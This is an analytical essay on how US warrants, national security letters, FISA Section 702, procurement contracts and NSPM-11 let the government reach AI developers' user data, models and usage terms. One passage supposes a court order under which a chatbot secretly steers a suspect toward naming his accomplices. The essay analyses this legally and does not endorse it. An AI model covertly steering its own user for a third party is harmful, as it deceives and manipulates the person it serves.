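The Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets out how criminal investigators can get data from a company that carries or stores people's messages. A subpoena is enough for a user's name, address and payment details. Prosecutors usually issue it in a grand jury's name, and no judge sees it unless the company asks one to cancel it. For more revealing records, such as a log of whom somebody wrote to, investigators must show a judge specific facts that make the records relevant. For the messages themselves, they generally need a search warrant, which a judge grants only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime.

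Congress wrote the Act with e-mail in mind, but Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that it also covers chatbots. For more than 20 years, courts have treated a visit to a website as an electronic communication, even though only a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search terms as content. By the same reasoning, a prompt and the model's answer are content, and investigators need a warrant for either. The argument rests on analogy and legislative history, not on a ruling about a chatbot.

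If the argument is right, the Act also protects users against informal requests. It bars the companies it covers from voluntarily giving the government the content of messages, except in emergencies and a few other cases. A developer would therefore normally break the law if it handed over someone's conversations just because an intelligence officer asked for them.

To stop a company from telling a user about a warrant for stored data, investigators have to ask a judge for a separate gag order. The judge must find reason to believe that telling the user would cause a specific harm, such as danger to a witness or the destruction of evidence. Judges have granted these orders freely. When Microsoft sued the government over the practice in 2016, it said it had received 2,576 demands with gag orders in 18 months, and that 1,752 of the orders had no end date. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request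 Policy* (2026) promises to notify users before disclosing their data unless the law prohibits it, with exceptions for emergencies and similar cases. If a gag order prevents this, the company promises to notify them after the order expires.

### The first known warrant for ChatGPT prompts

In October 2025 a court in Maine unsealed a search warrant addressed to OpenAI. *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data* (Brewster, 2025) called it the first known federal warrant for OpenAI user data. The agency that sought it, Homeland Security Investigations, investigates crimes and does not gather foreign intelligence.

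An undercover agent had been chatting with the unidentified administrator of several child abuse sites, who mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and the answers. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) recounts that the government gave OpenAI two of the prompts with their answers and demanded the name, address and payment details of whoever had typed them, along with that person's other conversations. OpenAI apparently complied by providing a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public.

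Investigators use most warrants to look for evidence about a known suspect, but they used this one to identify a person from a piece of text. Pfefferkorn thought this was acceptable because two distinctive prompts with long answers were very unlikely to match the wrong account. A similar warrant for a common question could identify thousands of people who weren't suspected of anything. OpenAI's policy requires a request to identify the account "unambiguously", but it is unclear how the company would apply that rule to a prompt that many people had typed.

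A company's decisions about how it stores data can matter more than its legal arguments. Police demands to identify everyone who had been near a crime scene once made up over a quarter of the American warrants Google received. Google then changed how it stored location data and could no longer comply. An AI developer that kept no old conversations would likewise have little to hand over, though it would lose features that users like.

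The FBI has obtained at least one user's prompts in the same way, through a sealed warrant to xAI, the developer of Grok. Investigators already knew who that suspect was.

### National security letters

The FBI can demand some records without going to a judge by issuing a national security letter. A senior official, who may be the head of a field office, signs the letter and states that the records are relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying. The FBI can use the letter to demand a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records from a communications company. It cannot use the letter to demand a user's prompts or the AI's answers, and the list of records does not include models or their weights.

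The FBI can attach the gag on its own authority by certifying that disclosure could endanger national security or cause certain other harms. A company that objects can make the government defend the gag in court. Since a 2015 reform, the FBI has also had to reconsider each gag after three years and when the investigation closes. A federal appeals court upheld this system in 2017, so a developer that received a letter today could challenge its own gag but would be unlikely to overturn gags in general.

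### Section 702 directives

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is the law behind PRISM, and it suits intelligence agencies much better than a warrant. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that a court approves the surveillance programme as a whole rather than each target. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence first write rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching what the agencies collect. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which normally meets in secret, then reviews the rules and can approve them for up to a year. The two officials can then send companies directives to assist, and the agencies give those companies e-mail addresses or other identifiers of foreigners they believe to be abroad.

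The government estimates that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). A foreigner who discusses his plans with a chatbot could become a target, just as he could by using an American e-mail service. Critics mainly object that the government also collects messages from Americans who write to targets, and that the FBI then searches for those Americans without a warrant. The FBI did so 7,413 times in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022. Chatbots would probably change this problem, because a target using one is usually writing to a machine. Americans' messages would still be collected when a target pasted in their letters or shared a workspace with them.

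A directive may require a company to provide "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary to accomplish the acquisition". The company must also protect the secrecy of the collection, so the government needs no separate gag order. The company can challenge the directive only in the same secret court.

### Which companies count as providers

Only an "electronic communication service provider" has to obey a Section 702 directive. The original definition covered telephone companies, services that let people send messages, services that store or process data for the public, and any other communication service with access to messages. In 2022 the surveillance court ruled that one company, whose name is still secret, did not meet this definition, and the surveillance appeal court agreed in 2023. The New York Times later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the dispute concerned a data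 centre.

Congress responded with the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024. JURIST's *Controversy and Change* (2024) identifies Section 25 as the provision that broadened the definition. The section added any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. Goitein (2026), who is at the Brennan Center for Justice and opposes the change, told Congress in January that it reached "a dizzying range" of American companies and organisations. The Justice Department had promised senators in 2024 that it would apply the new wording only to the type of company in the court case. That promise is not in the statute, and a later administration could drop it.

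AI developers probably fell within FISA's definition of a provider before 2024. Two of the definition's original categories are defined by the same family of laws as the Stored Communications Act, so if Pfefferkorn is right about warrants, a company that hosts a chatbot is very likely a provider under FISA as well. OpenAI and Anthropic both mention FISA demands in their published reports, which suggests their lawyers do not consider them exempt. No published decision of the surveillance court settles the question.

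The 2024 change matters more for the developer's suppliers. A firm that maintains a chatbot's servers may offer no communication service of its own, but it has access to equipment that stores conversations. Read literally, the law would let the government direct that firm to help in secret, and the developer might never learn of it. How much the firm could hand over would depend on whether the developer had encrypted the data and who held the keys.

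### A repealed law that companies must still obey

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. After the House rejected both a five-year renewal and the 18-month renewal President Trump wanted, Congress extended the law to 30 April, New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported. A second extension, which The Washington Times (2026) put at 45 days, kept the law in force into June. Democratic support then collapsed, partly because Trump had chosen a political ally, Bill Pulte, to lead the intelligence community temporarily. The law lapsed on 12 June.

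Collection continued regardless, because orders and directives already in force last until their own expiry dates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The surveillance court issued an opinion and order on 17 March, according to a senators' letter in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), and *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that collection must stop on 17 March 2027. Until then, the companies remain legally protected against customers' lawsuits, and the court can hold a company in contempt for disobeying.

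In 2008, the surveillance court rejected Yahoo's argument that the government could no longer enforce a directive because the law behind it, the forerunner of Section 702, had expired. Documents released in 2014 showed that the government had asked for a fine of $250,000 a day if Yahoo kept refusing to comply. McDaniel (2026) reported in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that people on all sides of the surveillance debate expected any new challenge to fail too, though some worried that companies might stop supplying data while it was pending.

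*Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that in November supporters of the law hoped to revive it through the annual defence bill, before newly elected members took their seats. Civil liberties groups opposed the plan because they wanted a full debate and a warrant requirement for searches about Americans. Congress had not renewed the law by early December. If it has not done so by next March, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. They could still obtain a spy's chatbot conversations, but not those of a long list of foreigners who merely might know something useful.

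### What the companies disclose

Every six months, OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of ordinary government requests. In these counts, "content" means prompts, answers and uploaded files, while "non-content" covers names, payment details and similar records.

| Company and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
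| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

Government requests to OpenAI for user data rose from 71 to 794 in 18 months. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives the newest figures. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* shows that in the second half of 2025 the company disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests and only one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* shows that it supplied data for both content requests and for seven of the 20 others. These numbers are small for services with so many users, but they are growing quickly, as they did at Google once the police learned what data it kept.

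Google's figures are of little use for studying AI requests, because its transparency report covers the whole company and has not counted Gemini requests separately. Governments around the world made more than 200,000 requests to Google in the first half of 2023, and a demand for someone's Gemini conversations would be counted together with those for Gmail or YouTube.

None of these counts includes national security letters or FISA demands. A company under a gag order may publish the numbers of those demands only in bands set by law. It can report a combined total in bands of 250 every six months, or in bands of 100 once a year after a year's delay. It can also list the types separately, in bands of 500 or 1,000. Twitter sued for the right to publish exact numbers and lost on appeal in 2023.

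OpenAI reported "0-249" national security demands for the second half of 2025, affecting "0-249" accounts. The range includes zero, and a rise from ten demands in one half-year to 200 in the next would not change it. It also does not show which agency made a demand or whether the agency wanted names or whole conversations. A company that has received no demands is under no gag order and could say so, but it might report the range anyway so that a later change from "none" would not reveal its first demand.

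If OpenAI counted correctly, the band rules out the possibility that agencies were demanding data on thousands of its accounts, as they do with the big e-mail services. The government had almost 350,000 targets under Section 702 that year, so even 249 accounts would be fewer than one for every thousand targets. Google has reported FISA demands for the content of tens of thousands of accounts in a half-year, and at that scale a band of 500 is quite informative.

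A search like the one Yahoo reportedly carried out could still fit inside OpenAI's band. The law has companies count the identifiers the government targets, so one order to scan every user's conversations for a single phrase might count as one demand and one identifier. However, OpenAI describes the accounts as "impacted", which could be read more broadly. Anthropic's latest band, 0 to 99, is narrower but covers an earlier period, 2024.

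The bands also omit demands sent to other companies. Many businesses use these models through a cloud company, and an order served on that company would appear, if anywhere, in the cloud company's report.

### Could an order reach the weights?

A criminal investigator could probably obtain a copy of a model's weights if they were evidence. If an employee stole them, for instance, prosecutors might need to compare the stolen file with the original. A grand jury can subpoena almost any kind of document, data or object, and a company that objected would have to persuade a judge that the demand was unreasonable. But this power exists to investigate crimes, so an agency that wanted the weights because the model was good at breaking into networks would have no criminal case on which to base a subpoena. A judge could also set strict conditions on any copy that prosecutors received.

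Section 215 of the Patriot Act once gave intelligence investigators something closer to a general power of this sort, by letting the FBI ask the surveillance court for "any tangible things" relevant to a national security investigation. That provision expired in March 2020, except for investigations already under way, and the remaining power covers only the records of a few types of business, such as hotels, storage firms and car rental companies. Section 702 does not replace the lost power, because the assistance it compels must serve the collection of a target's communications, and model weights are not communications.

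The best precedent for forcing a company to hand over its most valuable secret is the case of Lavabit, a small encrypted e-mail service. In 2013 the FBI wanted to monitor one customer, Edward Snowden, and a court ordered the owner to give up the encryption key that protected the traffic of all of its roughly 400,000 users. He first supplied the key as 11 pages of tiny print. After the judge imposed a fine of $5,000 a day, he handed over a usable copy and shut the service down. An appeals court upheld the penalty without deciding whether the order was lawful, because he had failed to raise his main objections in time.

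The Lavabit case shows that a judge may let an investigation of one person expose all of a service's users. An order for a model's weights would go further, because the FBI needed Lavabit's key to read the customer's traffic, while an AI developer can supply a suspect's conversations without handing over the model.

### Apple, the FBI and orders to write software

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered the husband's work iPhone but could not unlock it, and ten wrong passcode guesses might have erased the data. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write a version of its operating system that would turn off the automatic erasure and let a computer try passcodes rapidly. The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions".

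The government relied mainly on a 1977 Supreme Court decision that required a telephone company to help the FBI install devices that recorded dialled numbers. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how heavy the burden was and whether the FBI needed the help. Prosecutors argued that Apple was closely connected because it had designed the phone to run only software that Apple had signed. They called the burden modest for such a large company, and Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks. Prosecutors also argued that the software would work on only one phone and would never have to leave Apple's premises, that Congress had not forbidden such an order, and that the Act existed for situations that no other law covered.

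Apple replied that Congress had already dealt with the subject in a 1994 law, which makes telephone companies build networks that the police can tap but exempts information services and bars the government from dictating the design of equipment. Apple argued that a court could not use an old general statute to supply a power that Congress had chosen to withhold. It also said that the telephone company had only lent the FBI equipment and staff it already had, whereas Apple would have to create a tool it considered dangerous. Apple did not believe the tool would be used only once, because other prosecutors also had phones they wanted unlocked. It also argued that computer code is speech, and that the Constitution prevents the government from forcing a company to write what it does not believe.

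No court decided between these arguments in the San Bernardino case, because the FBI paid an outside firm to open the phone and withdrew in March. In a separate drug case in New York, another magistrate judge had already sided with Apple, mostly because Congress had considered such a power and not granted it. The government appealed, then dropped that case too after someone gave it the passcode. The claim that only Apple could help with the San Bernardino phone was weaker than it appeared. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had not consulted all of its own experts before it went to court, and that one unit's contractor had almost finished a way into the phone.

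Under either side's argument, an agency could not use the Act to get a copy of a model to use as it liked. The Act helps a court exercise a power it already has, such as enforcing a warrant, and there is no warrant for acquiring a useful product. The same objection applies to an order for a version with fewer refusals, unless an investigator could show that a particular search depended on it. The Defense Production Act, a law about industrial supply, is a separate matter.

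A hidden change to a model is harder to dismiss. Suppose the FBI had a valid order to monitor one suspect's future conversations and asked the developer to make the chatbot flag any mention of explosives, or steer him towards naming his accomplices. Flagging is close to the technical assistance that wiretap law already requires companies to give. The developer might not even have to change the model, because it could run a filter over the suspect's account, which would be much less work than Apple faced.

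Apple's objections would be stronger against steering. The government would be dictating the words a company's product uses with its customer, so the free speech argument would no longer depend on treating computer code as speech. The developer could also cite a 2003 appeals court decision about an in-car emergency service. The FBI had used the system's microphone to listen to passengers, which stopped the service from working properly. The court held that wiretap law could require a company to help, but not in a way that disabled the service its customer was paying for. A chatbot secretly steered for the police might fail that test, although it could still answer the user's ordinary questions.

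FISA's phrase "information, facilities, or assistance" could support a similar demand for technical help. In 2024, Congress permanently ended Section 702 collection of messages that merely mention a target. That makes a Yahoo-style search of everybody's conversations harder to justify under that section, but it does not limit the individual orders that FISA also allows. A court that accepted a demand to filter conversations would still have to go much further to approve retraining the model that every customer uses.

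These laws clearly reach user data but offer no evident way to compel the sale of a released model or early use of an unreleased one. No published decision addresses whether the government can compel changes to a model. The surveillance court could have considered such a case without the public knowing, because it hears the government in secret and its opinions often appear months or years later with passages removed. In April senators asked for the court's latest Section 702 opinion to be released within 15 days, but it was still unpublished in early December.

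## Intelligence agencies as customers

An agency that cannot order a developer to hand over a model can try to buy access to one. Official documents confirm that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have all signed contracts with the Pentagon since 2025, even where the terms are secret. In the contracts that have become public, the buyer is the Pentagon's AI office or a military command. Intelligence agencies' use of these companies' models is much less documented, and reports of the best-known example, the NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos, rely mostly on unnamed sources.

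### How an agency buys a model

The Pentagon buys most things under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long set of rules on competition, prices and record-keeping. To develop prototypes, Congress lets it pay companies under a looser contract called an other transaction agreement, and it can often move from prototype to full use without inviting new bids. These agreements are quicker to sign and harder for outsiders to find. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* explains that they are exempt from disclosure on USAspending.gov, a public record of federal spending, and that the database that does list them now requires a login.

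An agency can also buy access through a reseller. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, and Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract* describes a similar arrangement in which Anthropic works with Amazon and the software company Palantir to supply intelligence and defence agencies. The developer may then have no contract with the agency, so its usage rules bind the agency only if the reseller passes them on. TechRadar reported, citing several OpenAI employees, that the Pentagon had access to OpenAI's models through Azure in 2023. OpenAI's rules still banned military use at the time, but Microsoft's service had different policies.

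Before staff can use a model on a government network, an official has to sign an authorisation to operate, accepting the remaining security risks. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by "impact level". Level 6 holds information classified up to secret, and level 7 is for more sensitive material. Networks at these levels have no ordinary connection to the internet, so someone has to install the model inside them. In May 2024 Microsoft told Bloomberg that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud built for American intelligence agencies. The agencies still had to test and accredit the system.

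A "government version" can be the ordinary model packaged differently or a model that behaves differently. ChatGPT Gov is mostly the first kind. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes it as a version of ChatGPT that has extra administrative controls and runs on Microsoft's commercial or government cloud. Grok for Government also offered agencies xAI's existing models, including Grok 4, according to Dawn.

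When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said that it had built the models for national security customers, that they refused less often when working with classified material, and that agencies at the highest level of national security were already using them. This on-the-record statement by the seller documents access to models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic advertised the lower refusal rate as a feature, and nothing suggests that anyone forced the company to provide it.

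### The Pentagon's contracts

In June 2025 the Pentagon announced a prototype agreement with OpenAI, and in July it announced three more, with Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each allowed the government to spend up to $200 million, according to a Pentagon statement in Hürriyet Daily News' *Pentagon awards contracts to xAI, Google and OpenAI*. Actual spending can be far lower. Poulson, writing in spring 2026, found that the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million to OpenAI under its agreement. OpenAI had a bigger contract, worth $3.5 million, to train people at US Cyber Command, the military's hacking branch, to use AI platforms.

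A Freedom of Information Act lawsuit forced the release of more than 400 pages of these contracts, many of them heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes an exchange of information as well as a sale of software. The Pentagon could brief the companies on military missions and threats and give them test data. In return, the companies would brief officials on how their models performed, run tabletop exercises with them and forecast the risks of "subsequent near-term frontier AI models". Google was also to report on how adversaries were using AI. The unredacted parts therefore gave the Pentagon early knowledge of the technology's direction, but not early use of unreleased models.

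The next agreements moved the models onto classified networks. Axios reported in February 2026 that xAI had agreed to this. OpenAI signed on 27 February and Google followed in April. On 1 May the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight suppliers for levels 6 and 7: SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, a start-up that had not yet released a model publicly. Anthropic was not on the list because it had refused the Pentagon's terms.

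| Date | Arrangement | Sum | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **June–July 2025** | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI build prototypes for the Pentagon | Up to $200 million each | Documented |
| **Active in March 2026** | OpenAI trains Cyber Command staff | $3.5 million | Documented |
| **February 2026** | xAI on classified networks | Not public | Reported, then confirmed in May |
| **February 2026** | OpenAI on classified networks | Not public | Documented, with part of the text published |
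| **April 2026** | Google on classified networks | Not public | Deal documented, main terms reported |
| **May 2026** | Eight companies on classified networks | Not public | Documented, terms mostly secret |
| **From April 2026 or earlier** | The NSA uses Anthropic's Mythos | Unknown | Reported |

OpenAI's February contract lets the company's engineers work alongside military staff, including at the commands that run operations. The government completely blacked out the contract's "System Oversight" section.

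The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes another of the released papers, a disputed version of the contract under which OpenAI would supply "Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted a version with the same number. The government's lawyer confirmed that the disputed version was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and then said that it was not the final text. OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the phrase, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the final contract does not contain it.

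The Pentagon's spokesman said only that the phrase "does not appear in any active" contract with OpenAI, which would be true even if an earlier contract had contained it. OpenAI went further, saying it had never agreed to such language. The matching section of the 27 February contract is blacked out, so outsiders cannot check. The Pentagon's request for a model that refuses less is documented, since OpenAI itself says it was made, but whether OpenAI ever agreed is still in dispute.

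### Whether OpenAI's agreement covers the NSA

In a 2 March update to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, "like the NSA", would not use OpenAI's services, and that serving them "would require a new agreement". Sam Altman said it would require "a follow-on modification to our contract", according to a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg (2026). That sounds easier than a new agreement, because the two sides would only have to amend their existing contract.

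The exclusion applies to the Pentagon's own intelligence agencies, so it doesn't cover the CIA or the FBI, which would sign their own contracts. It also doesn't exclude intelligence work by other parts of the Pentagon, and military commands have their own intelligence staff. The contract text that OpenAI published includes a paragraph of rules for "intelligence activities", which suggests the company expected some. Cyber Command, which OpenAI was already training, has the same director as the NSA but is formally a military command.

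Outsiders also cannot verify the exclusion. The two new clauses that OpenAI published on 2 March are about surveillance of Americans and do not mention the NSA. By May the Pentagon was listing intelligence among the purposes of its classified agreements, and in July Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Hegseth whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February. No agreement between OpenAI and the NSA has become public, but OpenAI could have signed one after its March statement.

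### "Any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent Pentagon leaders a new AI strategy in a memo that the Department of War (2026) released that month. He called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and told staff to treat a supplier's ability to meet that deadline as a main criterion when buying.

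A contract with an any-lawful-use term lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the developer's own rules forbid it. To object to a use, the developer has to argue that it is illegal, not just that it breaks the usage policy. On secret work, the government's own lawyers may be the only people able to judge whether a use is legal.

A model may refuse some lawful uses even when an agency has permission for all of them, so the agency may also want control of the model's training and of the filters that the developer runs around it. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports, citing The Information, that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026) says the contract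 reportedly gives Google no right to "control or veto" the government's decisions.

Google has confirmed much less than has been reported. It told the Washington Examiner that it supports classified projects (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026), and told Reuters that it provides access to its commercial models on "industry-standard" terms. Neither statement contradicts the reported terms. Google also said that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but that doesn't show that its contract enforces these limits.

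The argument for allowing any lawful use is that voters and courts can hold a government to account for how it fights, but cannot do the same to a supplier. Even Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer and critic of military AI, told The Intercept that it was worrying for private companies to make decisions about warfare that are "ultimately state obligations". The argument against it is that some uses may be lawful only because lawmakers wrote the rules before anyone could do them cheaply.

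### Commercial data about Americans

Data brokers sell records of where phones have been, which websites people visit and what they buy. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. Government lawyers have argued that the ruling does not apply when an agency buys similar records on the open market. In a letter that Senator Ron Wyden released in January 2024, the NSA's director confirmed that the agency bought records of internet traffic, including traffic that never left the United States. He said the records did not include the content of messages, and the NSA did not buy location data from phones known to be in the country.

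With a capable model, an agency could link millions of such records and write a profile of everyone they cover. Each step might be lawful, because the agency paid for the data and the model reads only what an analyst could have read. A developer may still want to forbid this profiling. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that his company supported AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions" but insisted on a ban on mass domestic surveillance.

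The text of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon that the company published on 28 February allowed "all lawful purposes" and barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". A government lawyer could have argued that records anyone can buy are not private, or that monitoring under internal rules is constrained. After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on domestic surveillance of Americans that expressly includes "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". On its face, the ban forbids surveillance that the law may allow, and the Pentagon accepted it less than two months after Hegseth's memo. The Pentagon may not think the ban goes beyond the law, since OpenAI says officials already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal.

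The new wording still has gaps. It forbids "deliberate" tracking and "intentional" surveillance, so officials might argue that searching purchased data for foreign spies is neither, even if the model reads a million Americans' records in the process. It covers "U.S. persons and nationals", which leaves out most foreign students and visitors. OpenAI also says the contract holds the government to surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, but the published text cites a dated version only for the weapons directive. It cites the surveillance laws by name and year of enactment, and Congress often amends them.

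Warren asked in her letter whether the Pentagon uses AI to analyse purchased data and whether its contracts permit "incidental, non-targeted surveillance". She wrote that, despite earlier requests from Congress, the department had disclosed nothing about the contracts except that they allow all "lawful operational use".

### What NSPM-11 means for suppliers

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June, five months after Hegseth's memo. Several clauses in the White House text concern how much control a supplier can keep, although it does not contain the words "any lawful use".

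Clause 2(a), on partnerships with industry, places duties only on agencies, so a developer that declines a partnership breaks no rule. Clause 4(a) gives a better idea of which models Trump had in mind. It gave agencies until 3 October to speed up their purchasing "from multiple vendors" and catch up with what the public can use, which they can do with released models. Neither clause entitles an agency to an unreleased model.

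Buying from several companies also gives the government more bargaining power with each of them. Warren quotes a New York Times report that Pentagon officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its reservations about allowing any lawful use. This is a form of bargaining and does not by itself penalize Anthropic.

Clause 2(c) is the most demanding. It requires agencies to ensure that no company "possesses the capability" to disable or alter systems that the agencies rely on. A company that runs a model on its own servers always has that capability, even if it promises never to use it. The easiest way to satisfy the clause's literal wording would be to run a copy of the weights on government machines that the developer cannot reach. This gives agencies a reason to want the weights, but Trump expressly allowed "contractual clauses" as a method, so it is only an inference that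 he was asking for them.

Clause 2(c) also fits poorly with OpenAI's February agreement. OpenAI said it would run its own safety filters on the Pentagon's system and update them as it saw fit. Under 2(c), a company should not be able to "materially modify" such a system without the government's knowledge and approval, and a stricter filter might well count as a material modification. If a filter blocked a lawful task, officials could also say the company had prevented use of the system. Clause 2(c) could therefore achieve much of what Hegseth wanted from the "any lawful use" term.

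Clause 3(b) sets out the sanction, which is ending contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with these policies. Officials can end a contract "for convenience", which requires no fault and normally means paying for work already done, or "for default", which blames the supplier and can hurt its chances of winning other government business. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects agencies to turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements. Officials could then more easily end a contract for default if the supplier broke those requirements.

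The exceptions to 3(b) can cover operational needs, testing, threat intelligence and other critical work. Agency heads must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days, but they do not have to tell the public. An agency could therefore keep using a model from a company that the rest of the government was dropping without outsiders ever knowing.

Under clause 4(c), the NSA's AI Security Center and several departments are to help willing companies protect their models through threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, better physical security and "assisting with personnel vetting". Vetting could help a company keep out a foreign spy who might steal the weights. It would also give the government some influence over who works on the most sensitive projects, and a company that came to depend on it would find it harder to quarrel with the agencies that provide it. That last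 worry is an inference from the text, and no one has yet documented a case in which an agency used vetting as leverage.

Two less noticed clauses could affect OpenAI's exclusion of the NSA. Clause 2(b) directs agencies to share customised AI technologies with one another where possible, and clause 4(f) orders joint "data and model exchanges" across the national security agencies. A model that one part of the Pentagon had bought could reach the NSA through such an exchange unless the exclusion in the contract was worded to prevent it.

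Clause 2(d) bars surveillance that is "unauthorized or unlawful", which does not resolve the hard case of commercial data. EPIC, a privacy group, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Nobody can sue to enforce the memorandum, because under its final section it creates no legal rights. Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, so suppliers may face requirements that are not in the public text.

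### The NSA and Mythos

On 19 April Axios reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, although the Pentagon, its parent department, had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. One source said other parts of the department were using the model too. Anthropic had publicly named only 12 of the roughly 40 organisations with access. Axios did not know what the NSA was doing with the model, though most other users were looking for flaws in their own systems. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, the NSA did not respond, and Reuters could not verify the story. At this point the claim was *reported*, but thinly sourced.

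In early June, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA. Small Wars Journal noted that the engineers were there to use Mythos for intelligence tasks, but that its use in offensive operations was unconfirmed. Semafor wrote that the NSA was "apparently" using it for offensive purposes, but named no source of its own, so its article does not strengthen the claim. The engineers' presence is *reported*, and so is offensive use, but on weaker evidence.

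DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 23 June, in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5, a newer version of the model. The headline linked the loss to the supply chain dispute, but Defense One later linked it to the export-control dispute. The later explanation fits the dates better, because Anthropic had withdrawn its top models after a government directive on 12 June. Moon (2026) reported on 27 June, in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, that selected organisations were regaining access to the model. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

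The withdrawal of the models is documented, while the NSA's loss of access is reported. Clause 2(c), which Trump had signed a week before the directive, might not have prevented that loss, because it addresses shutdowns by companies and adversaries, and this shutdown resulted from a government order.

In the most detailed account, from August, current and former officials told The New York Times that the NSA was using versions of Mythos experimentally, according to Defense One's summary of the story. They said the agency was testing the defences of American military networks and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Finding a weakness is a step towards breaking in, but the officials did not say that the NSA had used Mythos in an attack. Defense One also mentioned "carveouts" with Anthropic but did not explain whether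 these were exceptions to the company's rules or to the Pentagon's ban. These claims are also *reported*.

The evidence that the NSA has used Mythos is strong. Several outlets have reported it over four months, apparently from different sources, and Senator Warner's account of what the NSA's director told him about the model supports these reports. None of the reports suggests that anyone forced Anthropic to supply the model, or that the agency has the weights. But neither side has published a contract, so outsiders do not know what the NSA pays, whether Anthropic can see how the agency uses the model, or whether the company's ban on domestic surveillance applies to that use.

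## Penalties for refusing terms: the Pentagon and Anthropic

While the NSA was reportedly using Mythos, its parent department, the Pentagon, was trying to remove Anthropic from its systems. Anthropic sued in two courts, and the Pentagon had to produce emails and internal memos. As a result, this is the best-documented case of a government penalising a frontier developer, and very little of the evidence comes from unnamed officials.

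### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, written in August 2026 by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Neither side disputed most of the facts in it.

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in March 2025 it started using Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. By January 2026 the Pentagon's terms of use were looser than an ordinary customer's, allowing foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

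Those terms had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". As an example of the latter, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes a system that identifies a target, decides that the conditions for an attack are met, and fires.

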